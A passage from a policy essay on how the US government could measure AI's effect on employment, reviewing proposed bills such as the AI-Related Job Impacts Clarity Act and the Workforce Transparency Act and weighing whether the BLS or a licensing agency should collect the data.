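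It seems clear that young people in office jobs have done worse than their peers, but how much of this AI has caused is still unsettled. One reason is that exposure scores estimate what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. Researchers studying remote work want detailed data on AI adoption in workplaces to separate its effects from those of remote work, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*.

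### What Congress has proposed to collect

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require employers to report the data. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI, and how many vacated posts they had decided not to fill. The Labor Department would also decide which large private companies must report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the monthly jobs figures, would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end, and an analysis of AI's net effect would follow twice a year.

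This would capture more than New York's tick-box, but it would still miss some effects on young workers. A company must report an unfilled post only if someone held it in the previous quarter, so a company that cancelled plans for 200 new graduate jobs would not have to report them.

The bill counts job losses that are "substantially due" to AI without defining the phrase. A bank that dismissed 100 analysts after buying an AI system and losing its largest client could defensibly report 100 or zero. The bill also has no penalty for failing to report. New York's AI Labor Information Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026, does have one. Companies that failed to file a yearly report could pay up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The governor had not signed the act by late July.

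The June U.S. House draft of the Great American AI Act relied more on official statistics. It would have added AI questions to five surveys, including the business survey and the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The questions would have covered the kind of AI people use, how often they use it, and how it changes their tasks, skills and output. Asking workers as well as managers would help, because employees often use AI without telling their employer. However, the draft authorised no extra money for the surveys, so the new questions would have competed with existing ones.

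The draft also included a pilot project to track where workers in at least 15 occupations go next. A decline in customer service jobs would be much less worrying if the staff were moving into better jobs. Layoff notices would have included an estimate of the percentage of job losses due to AI, though any good-faith estimate would have been enough.

Its most original idea was to test the government's forecasts. Officials would have published a range for employment in each of at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead, normally from the 20th to the 80th percentile of what they expected. They would later have compared the forecasts with the actual numbers and with the results of simpler methods, such as extending the existing trend. About nine of 15 results should fall inside the ranges. If only three did, Congress would know to trust the next forecasts less. None of these provisions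 is in the FRONTIER Act.

### Who should do the counting

The BLS is better suited than a licensing agency to do most of this work. Federal law generally bars officials from using information against a company that provided it for statistical purposes, which makes frank answers more likely. Alder would be more guarded if the office asking how many tasks its customers had automated could also suspend its licence.

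A licensing agency would also be reporting on the results of its own decisions. If it approved Alder-4 and call-centre jobs then fell, its leaders would have a reason to blame interest rates. A levy based on AI spending, the funding method suggested earlier, would add to this conflict of interest because the agency's income would grow with the industry.

The BLS has weaknesses too. In August 2025 President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it published weak jobs figures. About a third of households don't answer its main survey, and that autumn's government shutdown left it without household data for October. Staff at a congressional office could check the BLS's methods without fearing the President, but would still need somebody else to collect the data.

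The licensing agency would have two sources of data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lacks. While testing a model for safety, it could measure which job tasks the model can do, though it could not predict job losses from the results. It could also require developers to hand over usage data as a condition of their licences.

Existing proposals would make sharing that data voluntary. In April 2026 Warner and Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Workforce Transparency Act, which would let companies send the Labor Department combined, anonymous figures on how people use AI. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Brynjolfsson among the bill's supporters. The June draft had a similar programme and would have barred officials from using the data for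 regulatory enforcement.

Companies may well support these bills because they want better policy, but a voluntary scheme lets them stop reporting when their numbers look bad. Suppose one company, Alder, handles 60% of workplace AI use, and 50% of the tasks its customers give it are fully automated. A rival handles the other 40%, and 20% of its tasks are fully automated. The average across both companies is 38%. If Alder stops reporting, the published figure drops to 20%, and automation appears to have fallen by almost half.

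The June draft would have made the government depend on companies for analysts as well as data. The draft's Labor Department research hub on AI and work could have borrowed employees from private companies, with or without paying for them. An Alder economist, for example, might have helped write the official account of Alder's effect on jobs.

Splitting the work between two agencies would avoid most of these problems. Each licensed developer would send the BLS the same monthly counts by task and industry, but no users' conversations. The licensing agency's auditors would compare a sample of the counts with the company's own logs, and the BLS would publish the combined figures every quarter. With only two large developers, either could work out the other's numbers by subtracting its own from the total, so the BLS would sometimes have to withhold detail. The counts would also miss the use of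 models that people download and run on their own computers, which only surveys of workers and businesses could pick up.
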